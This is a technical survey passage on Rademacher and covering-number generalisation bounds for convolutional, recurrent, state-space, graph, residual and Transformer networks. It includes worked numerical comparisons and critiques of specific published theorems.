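Theorem 2.1 treats β below 5 separately, with a complexity term proportional to βλ√(W/n), which vanishes with β. In their 2019 paper on convolutional networks, Ledent and colleagues object that the theorem's bound is at least of order √(W/n) even for weights arbitrarily close to their initial values. This is true of the formula above, but not of the complexity term for small β.

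### Counting each filter once, with norms

The approach of Ledent and colleagues keeps the norms outside the logarithm and removes the copies in another way. They treat every patch of every image as a separate data point for one small linear map, the filter. With n images and 1,024 patches each, that makes 1,024n points. This would not help if the size of the cover grew in proportion to the number of points, so they measure distance by the largest error at any point. For a filter within Frobenius distance a of its reference and patches of length at most b, an older result of Tong Zhang then gives a cover at radius η with

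ln N(η) ≤ (36a²b²/η²) · log₂[(8ab/η + 7) · mnU],

where m is the number of output channels and U the number of patches. The patches appear only inside the logarithm.

The analysis of the next layer uses the Euclidean length of the error over the whole image, not the largest error at one position. Converting from the largest error to the Euclidean length introduces a factor of √w, where w is the number of positions left after pooling. In a simplified form of their Theorem 3, each convolutional layer contributes √w times the (2,1) norm of the filter, instead of the (2,1) norm of the full matrix. For the averaging kernel, this is 32/3 ≈ 10.7 instead of 341. With 2 × 2 pooling, w falls to 256 and the contribution falls to 5.3.

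The full theorem also replaces the Euclidean norm of each layer's input with the largest norm of any patch in that input. If all pixels in a 32 × 32 image have equal magnitude, the norm of a 3 × 3 patch is only 3/32 of the image's norm. But this version of the bound also divides by the patch norms in later layers, so if those are small too, much of the gain disappears.

Ledent and colleagues explain that the advantages of their bound and Long and Sedghi's cannot be combined, because the proof requires choosing which quantities go inside the logarithm. Their 2025 rank-based bounds, which mix the two approaches, also extend to convolutional networks. Their 2025 paper gives √(WL/n) as the tightest parameter-counting rate, including the factors of L hidden in logarithms.

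### Sparse connections instead of shared weights

A convolution is also sparse, meaning that each output depends on only a few inputs. *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (Galanti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses only this property, so its bound would hold even if every position had its own filter.

They adapt the exponential peeling of Golowich and colleagues. The output of one unit depends on q positions in the layer below, each of which is the output of a smaller network. The sum of q squares is at most q times the largest one, so the proof can continue with a single position at the cost of a factor √q. Following one path down to the input in this way gives

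Rad_S(F) ≤ (ρ/n) · (1 + √(2L ln(2q_max))) · √( q_1 ⋯ q_L · max_j Σ_i ‖x_ij‖² ).

Here ρ is the product of the kernels' Frobenius norms (using the spectral norm for the last layer), q_l is the number of positions that feed into a unit in layer l, and x_ij is pixel j of image i.

The product q_1 ⋯ q_L can grow exponentially with depth, but Galanti and colleagues show that the small size of single pixels can cancel this growth. If the units in each layer read non-overlapping pairs of positions, the product is 2^L, but the image also has 2^L pixels, so a typical pixel has only 1/2^L of the image's squared norm. This cancellation fails when patches overlap, because the product can far exceed the number of pixels. For example, ten layers of 3 × 3 kernels give 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, for an image of 1,024 pixels.

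The experiments plot only ρ/√n, which falls below 1 for n above 10,000, and omit the bound's other factors. The smaller network has four 3 × 3 convolutional layers and a final layer that takes input from 25 positions. For this network, the omitted factors multiply to about 2,900 with pixel vectors of norm 1, so the theorem's bound is vacuous.

### One network, six bounds

The row-wise theorem of Golowich and colleagues avoids the problem of repeated copies because it depends on the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which does not change when a row is repeated. Ledent and colleagues mention it as an exception, though the theorem does not cover pooling or losses on several outputs.

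To compare the bounds, consider nine averaging layers with ReLUs on 32 × 32 images of length 1, followed by one output whose 1,024 weights all equal 1/32. Let γ = 1. Each bound is a number divided by √n:

| Bound | Evenly lit images | All brightness in one fixed pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues, Frobenius norms of full matrices | 8.4 × 10⁹ | 8.4 × 10⁹ |
| Bartlett and colleagues, full matrices | 9,200 | 9,200 |
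| Ledent and colleagues, 2019, simplified form | 300 | 300 |
| Long and Sedghi, identity as initial kernel, last layer fixed | 31 | 31 |
| Galanti and colleagues | 13 | 430 |
| Golowich and colleagues, row-wise | 8.5 | 270 |

The three middle rows of norms and parameters (Bartlett; Ledent; Long and Sedghi) leave out constants and logarithms, so the ranking of the smallest entries means little. The bounds from the two theorems of Golowich and colleagues differ by nine orders of magnitude entirely because they use different norms.

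The bound from Galanti and colleagues does best on averaging kernels, where √9 times the kernel's Frobenius norm equals its operator norm. An identity kernel, with a single weight of 1, also has operator norm 1 but contributes a factor of 3 per layer. Nine such layers raise the bound's entry for evenly lit images from 13 to about 260,000, while the row-wise entry stays at 8.5. Ledent and colleagues make the same criticism in their 2025 paper, describing the bound as exponential in depth unless the filters cover a single position.

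### A claim of non-vacuous bounds

*On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (Truong, 2022) reports a non-vacuous Rademacher bound for a convolutional network that tells handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The network has two convolutional layers and one dense layer, all with sigmoid activations, and is trained on 12,665 examples. The bound on the error rate is 12.1%, and the test error is 0.095%.

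The bound multiplies the sums of absolute weights in each layer, much as the row-wise theorem does. The sigmoid is a constant plus an anti-symmetric function, and for anti-symmetric activations peeling adds no factor of 2 per layer, as Neyshabur and colleagues noted in 2015. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, which over three layers divides the complexity term by 64, from 5.2 to 0.081.

The reported numbers are inconsistent, however. A complexity of 0.00504 with 784 pixels implies that the three layers' factors multiply to about 0.02. Any score can change by at most this product times the largest change in a pixel. Truong's theorem assumes pixel values between −1 and 1, so no score could vary by more than about 0.04 over all images. Yet the 12.1% requires that over 99% of the training examples have a margin above 0.5. A likely explanation is that the formula for the second convolutional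 layer adds up only nine weights per filter. In a standard network, each of these filters also sums over the first layer's 32 channels, which could make the factor up to 32 times larger and the bound vacuous.

The theorem has a second error. Truong's own lemma adds 0.5/√n = 0.0044 to the complexity at a dense layer, because the sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero. The theorem instead multiplies this term by the complexity of the earlier layers, which makes it negligible. Adding the term for the last layer alone would raise the bound to about 19%.

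The proof that the complexity of ReLU networks does not depend on depth also has a gap. It writes the ReLU as (x + |x|)/2 and enlarges the class to include absolute values. The next step must remove a weight matrix from inside an absolute value, which the lemma for linear maps does not cover. For three or more classes, the proof also assumes that the other classes' scores have the same order on every input.

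### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence x_1, x_2, … and updates a state s_t at each step:

s_t = σ(U s_{t−1} + V x_t), with output A s_t.

After 100 steps, the first input has passed through U 100 times. If ‖U‖ = 1.1, the product of spectral norms includes the factor 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A covering bound for independent matrices would also count U's contribution 100 times, multiplying the correction factor by 100^(3/2) = 1,000.

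Chen, Li and Zhao (2019), in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, cover the parameters, as Long and Sedghi do. For 1-Lipschitz activations, a change in U moves the output at step t by at most its Frobenius norm times

t · B‖A‖‖V‖ · (‖U‖^t − 1)/(‖U‖ − 1).

For ‖U‖ = 1.1 and t = 100, the fraction is about 138,000, but it enters the covering number only through a logarithm. The size of the state also matters, and here the activation helps. With tanh, no coordinate of the state exceeds 1, however large U is. For inputs of length at most 1, the gap is then of order

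(√W ‖A‖/(γ√n)) · min{ W^(1/4), ‖V‖(‖U‖^t − 1)/(‖U‖ − 1) },

times the square root of a logarithm that contains the same fraction.

For 100 inputs, 100 state units and 10 outputs, W is 21,000. With ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = γ = 1 and t = 100, the numerators, including the logarithm but not the constant, are:

| ‖U‖ | Fraction | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4,400 |
| 1 | 100 | 6,000 |
| 1.1 | 138,000 | 7,600 |

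An earlier PAC-Bayes bound by Zhang, Lei and Dhillon (2018), as quoted by Chen and colleagues, contains the factor √W t²‖U‖^t, which is about 2 × 10¹⁰ in the last case. The new bound avoids this growth only because the hidden state is bounded. In a ReLU network the state is unbounded, so the fraction, which equals 138,000, would remain outside the logarithm. Even 4,400/√n falls below 1 only with about 20 million sequences.

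Each example in this theorem is a whole sequence, so the sequences must be independent of each other, but the steps within one may be dependent. Chen and colleagues also treat gated networks such as the LSTM, where the gates can contribute extra decaying factors.

*Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and Ma, 2024) gives a more recent bound for the same basic architecture. It assumes limits on the Frobenius and spectral norms and, for the ramp loss, is tighter than earlier bounds under the same assumptions. It was the smallest of the existing bounds on three public datasets, though it may still be vacuous.

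Recent Rademacher bounds for spiking networks of integrate-and-fire units, which exchange timed pulses, grow exponentially with both depth and the duration of the spike sequences.

### State-space models

State-space models use a linear recurrence, s_t = U s_{t−1} + V x_t, and then apply a nonlinear function to the output of each step separately. Because there is no nonlinearity between successive multiplications by U, a proof can use the power U^t directly instead of bounding its norm by ‖U‖^t.

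The product bound can be much larger than the norm of the matrix power itself. The 2 × 2 matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and 1 above it has spectral norm 1.21, so the product bound after 100 steps is about 150 million. But both eigenvalues are 0.5, and the hundredth power is practically zero. A linear recurrence is stable when all eigenvalues of U have absolute value below 1, which is a weaker condition than ‖U‖ < 1. With a ReLU between the steps, this eigenvalue condition is no longer enough to guarantee stability.

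Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy (2024), in *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures*, prove what is, to their knowledge, the first generalisation bound for deep state-space models. They measure each recurrence by system norms from control theory, which add up the effect of an input over all later steps. If ‖U‖ ≤ β < 1, summing a geometric series shows that one of these norms is at most ‖A‖‖V‖/(1 − β), plus a term for any direct connection from input to output. With ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, the first term is 10 for β = 0.9 and 1,000 for β = 0.999. The bound is therefore larger for models that retain information about their inputs for longer.

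To combine the blocks, they define a property of a class of maps Φ between sequence spaces. For constants μ and c, and any set of possible inputs u_1, …, u_n, it requires

E sup ‖(1/n) Σ ε_i φ(u_i)‖ ≤ μ · E sup ‖(1/n) Σ ε_i u_i‖ + c/√n.

When one such class follows another, the μ of the composition is the product of their two μ's. Its c is the first class's c times the second class's μ, plus the second class's c. This is a general form of peeling. For a linear recurrence, μ is the system norm and c is zero.

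The resulting bound on the gap shrinks as 1/√n and does not contain the sequence length T, but it grows exponentially with the number of blocks. For example, six blocks with system norm 10, skip connections and nonlinear parts with μ = 1 give a factor of 11⁶, or about 1.8 million.

The bound's independence of sequence length also assumes that the Euclidean norm of the entire input sequence stays below a constant. If the input at every step has norm 1, a sequence of T steps has norm √T, so the bound is 100 times larger at 10,000 steps than at one. This growth is still much slower than exponential. Stability alone guarantees only that the system norm is finite, and that norm can be very large even when the matrices' eigenvalues are well inside the unit circle.

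### Graph networks

A message-passing network keeps a state s_v for every node v of a graph and updates all the states with the same weights:

s_v ← φ( V x_v + U ρ( Σ g(s_u) ) ),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. A sequence is the special case in which each node has one predecessor. For this reason the survey *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) can obtain the corresponding recurrent bounds by setting the degree to 1.

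If a node has up to d neighbours and each of their states changes by 1, the sum of those states can change by d. If φ, ρ and g are 1-Lipschitz, one step multiplies an error by at most d‖U‖, and K steps multiply it by at most (d‖U‖)^K. In the bound, the degree is part of the base and the number of steps is the exponent.

Garg and colleagues proved a Rademacher bound of this kind in 2020. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), by Liao and colleagues, restates it in full. For state width h and an output matrix A, its main term is

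(h‖A‖Z/(γ√n)) · √(logarithm), with Z = B‖V‖ + ‖U‖ · d · min{ b√h, B‖V‖M },

where M = ((d‖U‖)^K − 1)/(d‖U‖ − 1), and b limits the size of each coordinate of the state. The minimum plays the same role as in the recurrent bound. Take d = 10, K = 5, h = 64, and all norms equal to 1. Then M is 11,111, and without a limit on the states the factor hZ is about 7.1 million. With tanh, b = 1 and hZ is 5,184, although M still appears in the logarithm. If each node averages its neighbours' messages instead of adding them, the calculation runs with d = 1, and hZ is 384.

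These bounds for graph networks do not depend on the number of nodes. Bounds based on the VC-dimension grow with the size of the graph, according to *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*. The same survey says that the PAC-Bayes approach of Liao and colleagues tightened the result of Garg and colleagues.

For graph convolutional networks with one hidden layer, *Generalization bounds for graph convolutional neural networks via Rademacher complexity* (2021) gives a bound that depends on the degree distribution and the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that mixes neighbouring nodes, instead of the maximum degree. If every node has ten neighbours, this eigenvalue is 11 when the matrix sums the values of a node and its neighbours, and 1 when it averages them.

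### When all nodes belong to one graph

Garg and colleagues' bound assumes that the examples are separate, independent graphs. Many applications have only one graph, such as a citation network, with labels for some of its nodes. Treating the n labelled nodes as n independent examples is a mistake, because each prediction depends on the features of other nodes.

The first step of the Rademacher argument fails because it requires that replacing one example change the average loss by at most 1/n. After two message-passing steps in a graph of degree 10, one node's features can affect the predictions at up to 101 nodes, so the change can be as large as 101/n. Even if the features of different nodes are independent, the confidence term grows by a factor of 101, from 0.012 to 1.24 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The symmetrisation step also fails, because replacing one node with a fresh one changes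 the predictions at its neighbours too.

A transductive analysis avoids this by treating the graph and all its features as fixed, so the only randomness is in which nodes have labels in the training set. *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the transductive Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the network class can fit random labels on the graph's nodes. The bounds depend explicitly on the graph's edges and on how the network combines messages. They apply only to the unlabelled nodes of the same graph, so they give no guarantee when a network trained on one citation graph is used on another.

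## Skip connections, normalisation layers and attention

Convolutional and recurrent networks reuse their weights, but each layer is still a matrix followed by a fixed nonlinearity. Skip connections, normalisation layers and attention do not fit this form. The covering induction of Bartlett and colleagues can still handle a new kind of layer if we can bound how much it stretches differences between inputs and can cover its outputs. Skip connections meet both conditions easily, but normalisation and attention meet them only for restricted inputs. Published Transformer bounds therefore concern a simplified model.

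### Skip connections

A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks x ↦ x + g(x), where the skip connection carries x past the trainable part g. If g has Lipschitz constant c, the block has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + c. For 50 blocks with c = 0.1, the product of these bounds is 1.1⁵⁰, about 117. Blocks with g(x) = 0.1x attain this value, while blocks with g(x) = −0.1x give 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005. A bound that uses only the norm of g is the same in both cases. If c is at most 1/L in each of L blocks, the product stays below e at any depth.

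A linear block computes x + Ux = (I + U)x, so if the reference matrix is the identity, the weight matrix differs from it only by U. But a typical block computes x + A_2σ(A_1x), where x bypasses the nonlinearity, and no reference matrix can express that. For example, a ReLU layer whose weight matrix is the identity still sets the negative coordinates of x to zero, while a skip connection would preserve them.

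One remedy is to widen the layers so that they also carry x. The first matrix stacks A_1 on top of the identity, the nonlinearity acts only on the A_1x part, and the second matrix places A_2 next to another identity. The covering theorem still applies because this nonlinearity is fixed, 1-Lipschitz and maps zero to zero. If the reference matrices contain the same identity blocks, copying x adds nothing to the (2,1) distances. However, the spectral norms become √(1 + ‖A_1‖²) and √(1 + ‖A_2‖²). If ‖A_1‖ = 1 and ‖A_2‖ = 0.1, their product is 1.42 per block instead of 1.1. Over 50 blocks, that gives 43 million instead of 117. In a ReLU network, first rescaling A_1 and A_2 so that both have norm √0.1 brings the product per block back to 1.1.

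It is better to redo the induction. Let e_i be the approximation error after block i, and let η_i be the new error from approximating g_i. Then

e_i ≤ (1 + c_i) e_{i−1} + η_i.

The skip connection has no weights, so it does not add to the size of the cover. In a block with weight matrices A_1 and A_2, the norms of the activations grow by a factor of at most 1 + ‖A_1‖‖A_2‖. The covering bound therefore keeps its form, with the product of these factors over the blocks replacing the product of spectral norms. The ratio of (2,1) distance to spectral norm for each matrix is also multiplied by ‖A_1‖‖A_2‖/(1 + ‖A_1‖‖A_2‖), because an error made inside a block leaves it only through the trainable branch.

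Suppose both matrices in each of 50 blocks have spectral norm √0.1 and a ratio of 100. The reduced ratio is then 100/11. With B = γ = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 1.1 million/√n, compared with 3.5 million/√n for the widened network. Graf and colleagues prove covering bounds for networks built by composition and addition, which include residual networks.

Ordinary peeling also extends to skip connections, but each block contributes a factor of 1 + 2‖A_2‖‖A_1‖_F. If ‖A_2‖‖A_1‖ = 0.1 and the Frobenius norm of A_1 is ten times its spectral norm, this factor is 3, and 50 such blocks together contribute 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³.

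### Path norms for general ReLU networks

Expanding (1 + 0.1)⁵⁰ gives one term for each set of blocks that a signal can pass through while skipping the others. The path norm V in Barron and Klusowski's bound is the same expansion for individual weights, summing the products of absolute weights along all paths. Paths can now also start at a bias or skip layers, with each skip connection counted as an edge of weight 1.

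Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, prove a generalisation bound in terms of V for any ReLU network whose connections contain no cycle, including networks with skip connections, biases and max-pooling. V can be computed in one pass through the network, with every weight replaced by its absolute value, every input set to 1, and max-pooling units adding their inputs instead of taking the maximum.

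The proof is a form of peeling. In a ReLU network, one can rescale the weights without changing the function so that the absolute weights into each hidden unit sum to 1 and those into the output sum to V. Such a weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on one predecessor, so the proof can follow a single path back to the input, even if that path skips layers. For a network without pooling whose d input coordinates have size at most B, peeling inside an exponential gives a complexity bound of order VB√((L + ln d)/n), as in Barron and Klusowski's bound.

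Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves V unchanged but can change the product of spectral norms. However, V uses the absolute values of the weights, which removes all cancellation between paths. Suppose the matrices in the 50 blocks above are 1000 × 1000, with independent Gaussian entries and the same spectral norm of √0.1. Replacing the entries by their absolute values raises the growth factor of each block from 1.1 to about 17. The path norm is then about 10⁶¹, while the Lipschitz bound is still 117.

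### Batch normalisation

During training, batch normalisation standardises each unit's output using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. The network's output for one example therefore depends on the other examples in the batch, but the theorems require it to depend on that example alone.

At test time, a batch normalisation layer uses stored means and standard deviations. It is then a fixed scaling and shift, which we can merge into the preceding matrix and its bias. The bounds apply to this merged network if we also measure the training error in test mode. A post hoc bound holds for all weights at once, so it remains valid even though the merged weights depend on the training data through the stored statistics.

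The theorems require reference matrices that do not depend on the sample. This rules out merging the initial weights with the final normalisation statistics, because those statistics depend on the sample. The reference matrices can be zero, or the initial weights merged with scales chosen in advance.

The bound should be computed from the merged weights, because the unmerged weights can be rescaled to make it as small as one likes. Dividing the weights before a batch-normalised layer by 10 also divides the standard deviations by 10, so the network computes the same function (apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero). Doing this in ten layers divides the product of the unmerged spectral norms by 10¹⁰. The merged weights do not change under this rescaling, but their norms can be large. If a unit has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a trained scale of 1, merging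 multiplies its weights by 100.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which standardises the coordinates of one vector using their own mean and standard deviation. A common variant, RMSNorm, does not subtract the mean. These statistics are recomputed for every input, including at test time, so the normalisation cannot be written as a fixed matrix and merged into the weights.

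Layer normalisation gives every output a length of √h, where h is the layer width, before the trained scale is applied. This prevents activations from growing with depth, but it greatly magnifies short vectors. If a vector u has length t and its coordinates have mean zero, the inputs u and −u are 2t apart and their outputs are 2√h apart. The magnification is therefore √h/t, which has no upper limit as t shrinks. Implementations limit it by adding a small constant to the variance before taking the square root. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, the Lipschitz constant is 1/√10⁻⁵, or about 316, so ten such layers multiply the product of Lipschitz constants by about 10²⁵.

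If all centred vectors have length at least t, the normalisation's Lipschitz constant is at most √h/t. Checking this condition on the training data is not enough, because new inputs might give shorter vectors. An augmented loss like Wei and Ma's should be able to handle this by penalising short activations instead of long ones.

Transformer papers usually take the simpler route of replacing layer normalisation with a projection onto the unit ball, which shortens vectors longer than 1 to length 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The projection is 1-Lipschitz and keeps activations bounded. Unlike layer normalisation, it does not lengthen short vectors and is not invariant to the scale of the preceding weights, so the modified model can behave quite differently from the original.

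### Attention

A Transformer represents its input as T vectors x_1, …, x_T, called tokens, which may stand for pieces of text or patches of an image. An attention head computes a new vector for each token by averaging over all of them. For token x_τ, the output is

V(p_1x_1 + ⋯ + p_Tx_T), where p_t is proportional to exp(x_t · Qx_τ).

Softmax turns the scores x_t · Qx_τ into positive weights p_t that sum to 1. Training determines the value matrix V and the query-key matrix Q, which is usually the product of two smaller matrices.

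The weights p_t form a T × T matrix that mixes the tokens and depends on the input. Attention is therefore not a fixed nonlinearity between trained matrices, and bounding ‖V‖ and ‖Q‖ does not bound its Lipschitz constant. Consider three scalar tokens, 0, a and −a, with Q = V = 1. For the token at 0, all scores are zero and the output is the plain average. If this token moves slightly, its attention weights shift towards one of the other two tokens, and the output changes at a rate of (1 + 2a²)/3. This rate is 67 for a = 10 and about 6,700 for a = 100. It grows without limit as a increases, so attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs.

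### The covering proof for Transformers

In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) restore the Lipschitz property by bounding the norm of each token. In the simplest case, every token has norm at most 1. An input of T tokens can still have norm √T, and using that norm in the proof would add a factor of 100 for 10,000 tokens. They therefore measure every error by the token with the largest error instead of summing over tokens.

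The central step is a property of softmax. For any two lists of scores u and v,

Σ |softmax(u)_t − softmax(v)_t| ≤ 2 max |u_t − v_t|.

The number of tokens does not appear because the proof sums the absolute values of all partial derivatives of softmax, and this sum is 2 Σ p_t(1 − p_t) ≤ 2.

The constant 2 can be replaced by 1. If the scores change at rates between −1 and 1, the total rate of change of the attention weights is largest when every score's rate is 1 or −1. If the tokens with rate 1 have total weight q, this total rate is 4q(1 − q), which is at most 1.

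Now replace Q and V by approximations Q̂ and V̂. The output for any token moves by at most

2‖V‖ · max ‖(Q − Q̂)x_t‖ + max ‖(V − V̂)x_t‖.

The second term has no factor of T because the head takes an average, and an average of errors is no larger than the largest one. Covering a head therefore reduces to covering two linear maps on the tokens. With n examples there are nT tokens, and the cover must be accurate on all of them. As with the image patches in the convolutional bound of Ledent and colleagues, the number of points enters only through a logarithm. For a matrix with (2,1) norm at most b, the logarithm of the covering number at radius η is of order b² ln(hnT)/η². (The 2021 preprint used a different norm and had an extra factor of h². The (2,1) version is the published one.)

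A full block passes the head's output through a projection, a nonlinearity σ, another matrix C and a second projection. If σ is 1-Lipschitz, the largest token error after block i satisfies

e_i ≤ ‖C‖‖V‖(1 + 4‖Q‖) e_{i−1} + (new errors from C, V and Q).

The 1 in the bracket comes from averaging tokens that have moved. The 4 is the softmax constant, 2, multiplied by another 2 because both tokens in each score have moved.

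Because the projections limit every token's length to 1, a block's contribution to the bound includes the norms of the later blocks but not those of the earlier ones. Distributing the error budget as Bartlett and colleagues do gives, for L blocks with (2,1) norms at most b, a gap of order

b · c^L · L^(3/2) · √(ln(hnT)/n), where c = ‖C‖‖V‖(1 + 4‖Q‖),

ignoring further logarithms and assuming that c is at least 1.

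Edelman and colleagues remark that the exponential dependence on depth disappears if all spectral norms are at most 1. This does not follow from their recursion, where spectral norms of 1 give c = 5. Over 12 blocks, the factor is 5¹², or about 244 million. The better softmax constant reduces c to 3 and the factor to 3¹², or about 531,000. By this argument, avoiding exponential growth when ‖Q‖ = 1 requires ‖C‖‖V‖ to be at most 1/5, or 1/3 with the better constant.

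### What the logarithm of the input length means

The bound's main achievement is its weak dependence on T. For n = 50,000, lengthening the input from a thousand tokens to a million increases √ln(nT) by only 18%.

Edelman and colleagues apply this to functions that depend on only a small number s of the T tokens. They construct attention heads that select the s relevant positions, with query weights whose norm grows like ln(Ts) and other weights whose norms grow like s. Bounded-norm Transformers can therefore represent these sparse functions, and the sample size that the bound requires grows only slowly with T. However, the feedforward network that follows may need norms of order 2^s to compute an arbitrary function of the s selected bits, so the result is useful mainly for small s.

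They tested the prediction on random bit strings whose label was the AND of three hidden positions. With 400 bits there are about 10.6 million possible triples, so identifying the right one takes at least 23 yes-or-no labels. In their example runs, a Transformer overfitted with 100 training strings and learned the correct function with 200. The number of examples it needed grew more slowly than the string length T.

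These results assume a fixed positional encoding, the vector added to each token to mark its place in the sequence. A fixed encoding only changes the lengths of the token vectors. If the encoding is learned freely for each position, the logarithm of the covering number could grow linearly with T.

He and Xing analyse trainable encodings for a one-layer Transformer that receives t solved regression examples in its prompt. Without the encoding, their complexity bound shrinks as 1/√(nt), up to logarithms. The encoding adds a term of order √(d/n), for d input coordinates, which longer prompts do not reduce. The derivation assumes several Lipschitz constants and a limit on how much the encoding can change the predictor. Their simulations found a larger generalisation gap with trainable encodings, although a larger upper bound does not by itself prove that the gap is larger.

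### Removing the input length

Trauger and Tewari, in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, remove T from the bound altogether by covering the weight matrix instead of its outputs on the nT tokens. If the absolute values of W's entries sum to at most b, Maurey's lemma gives a finite list of matrices, at least one of which is within Frobenius distance η of W. That matrix's output is within η of W's output on every vector of Euclidean norm at most 1, however many tokens there are. The logarithm of the list's size is at most about b² ln(2h² + 1)/η².

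Removing T from the bound can loosen it much more than it tightens it. For h = 1,000, n = 50,000 and T = 1,000, replacing ln(hnT) by ln(2h² + 1) reduces the bound by a factor of 1.3. But the version without T uses the sum of the weights' absolute entries, as in the first preprint of the covering bound, and for dense weights this sum can be √h, or about 32, times the (2,1) norm. The bound with the logarithm of T is then smaller at any realistic input length. A second version avoids T and keeps the (2,1) norm, but it limits the sum of each token's absolute coordinates, which can also be √h times the token's Euclidean norm.

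For a single layer, Trauger and Tewari use peeling to remove the output weights, then C, then V, so that only Q needs a cover. Their multi-layer result reuses the induction of Edelman and colleagues and keeps its exponential dependence on depth.

Their experiment does not test the improvement. They trained a one-layer Transformer with two heads on 300 sequences, each labelled with the majority value of nine hidden positions, and found no trend in the gap for sequence lengths from 20 to 200. Over that range, √ln(hnT) grows by only 9%, which would be hard to detect with five runs per length, so the result is consistent with both bounds.

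### Faster rates for the excess risk

All of these bounds shrink as 1/√n. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, aim for 1/n. They bound a different quantity, the expected excess risk, which is how much worse the function with the lowest training loss performs on new data than the best function in the class. Their tool is the offset Rademacher complexity,

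E sup (1/n) Σ [ε_i f(x_i) − β f(x_i)²], for some β > 0,

where f ranges over differences between the loss of a predictor and the loss of the best one. The added penalty makes functions with large values less attractive. For a finite class of N functions, the expression is at most ln N/(2βn), whereas Massart's lemma gives √(2 ln N/n) for functions with values ±1. The penalty offsets the random fluctuations of each function, and only the cost of choosing among N functions remains.

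For an infinite class, one uses a cover of radius η, and the excess risk is at most of order

ln N(η)/n + η,

plus an approximation error if the class does not contain a good predictor. Whether this gives a rate of 1/n depends on how fast ln N(η) grows as η shrinks.

The rate claimed in the multi-layer theorem of Li and colleagues does not follow for norm-based covers, because the theorem takes the logarithm twice. The covering bound of Trauger and Tewari states that ln N(η) is at most Γ/η², where N(η) is the covering number at radius η and Γ combines the norms. The theorem uses ln(Γ/η²) instead of Γ/η². For Γ = 10⁶ and η = 0.01, this gives 23 instead of 10¹⁰. With the correct expression, the best single radius is about (Γ/n)^(1/3), and the excess risk shrinks only as n^(−1/3). Combining many radii, as in Dudley's integral, should improve this to about n^(−1/2), the usual rate.

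A rate of 1/n is plausible for matrices of limited rank, because ln N(η) then grows only like ln(1/η). Li and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the cover's size is a constant times r ln(1/η) for rank r. An h × h matrix of rank r has about 2hr free parameters, so this constant has to grow with h. A set of 36 matrices of width 768 and rank 64 has about 3.5 million free parameters, so the fast rate only becomes useful when n is well above that.

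They also treat inputs without a fixed length limit, by shortening inputs that exceed a threshold and accounting for the error this causes.

### Choosing the Schatten index after training

Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, reduce the dependence on depth for the same kind of block. They adapt the singular-value splitting of Ledent and colleagues, with a Schatten index p between 0 and 2 for each matrix. For a matrix W with singular values s_k, let S_p = Σ s_k^p, which is the rank at p = 0. If all spectral norms are bounded, the main term of their Theorem 3.1 is

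√(ln(nT)/n) · Σ_W S_p^(1/(p+2)) · (c^L L)^(p/(p+2)) · h^((p+1)/(p+2)),

where the sum runs over the three matrices of each block and c limits the error growth per block.

A union bound over a grid of indices allows p to be chosen after training, separately for each matrix, but adds a term of order √(L ln(L + ln h)/n). A smaller p reduces the effect of c^L, and at p = 0 this factor appears only inside logarithms.

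Their comparison assumes the same limit on all matrices: a Frobenius norm of at most F, a rank of at most r, or only a bounded spectral norm. Each entry is the leading factor that multiplies 1/√n, without logarithms:

| Bound | Frobenius norm at most F | Rank at most r | Spectral norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and Imaizumi | √F · c^(L/2) · L · h^(3/4) | √(rLh) | √L · h |
| Edelman and colleagues | F · c^L · L^(3/2) · √h | c^L · L^(3/2) · √(rh) | c^L · L^(3/2) · h |
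| Trauger and Tewari | F · c^L · L^(3/2) · h | c^L · L^(3/2) · √r · h | c^L · L^(3/2) · h^(3/2) |

For 12 blocks of width 768, rank 64 and c = 5, the factor in the rank column is 768 for Sakai and Imaizumi and about 2 × 10¹² for Edelman and colleagues. Even the smaller factor is below √n only when n exceeds about 590,000.

The table's first row assumes one index for all matrices, fixed before training. If the index is chosen after training, the theorem has an extra factor of √L, so the rank entry becomes L√(rh), or about 2,700 in the example. The entries for the two older bounds come from worst-case inequalities between norms. If a matrix has all its weight in one row, for example, its (2,1) norm equals its Frobenius norm, and the factor √h disappears from the entry for Edelman and colleagues in the table's first column.

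The last two columns of the first row are essentially parameter counts. A block has three h × h matrices, so L blocks have 3Lh² parameters, whose square root is √(3L) · h. If each matrix has rank r, the count is about 6Lhr. The improvement over the older bounds thus comes mainly from moving the norms into a logarithm, as Long and Sedghi did for convolutional networks.

### The test on BERT Miniatures

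Sakai and Imaizumi compared the leading factor of their bound with that of Edelman and colleagues' bound on the BERT Miniatures, a public collection of small trained language models with different depths and widths. They adapted both factors to BERT's architecture and divided each by its value at the smallest depth or width. Sakai and Imaizumi's factor grew more slowly with both depth and width. This compares only how parts of the bounds grow, so it does not show that either full bound is small, and Sakai and Imaizumi expect the absolute values to be vacuous.

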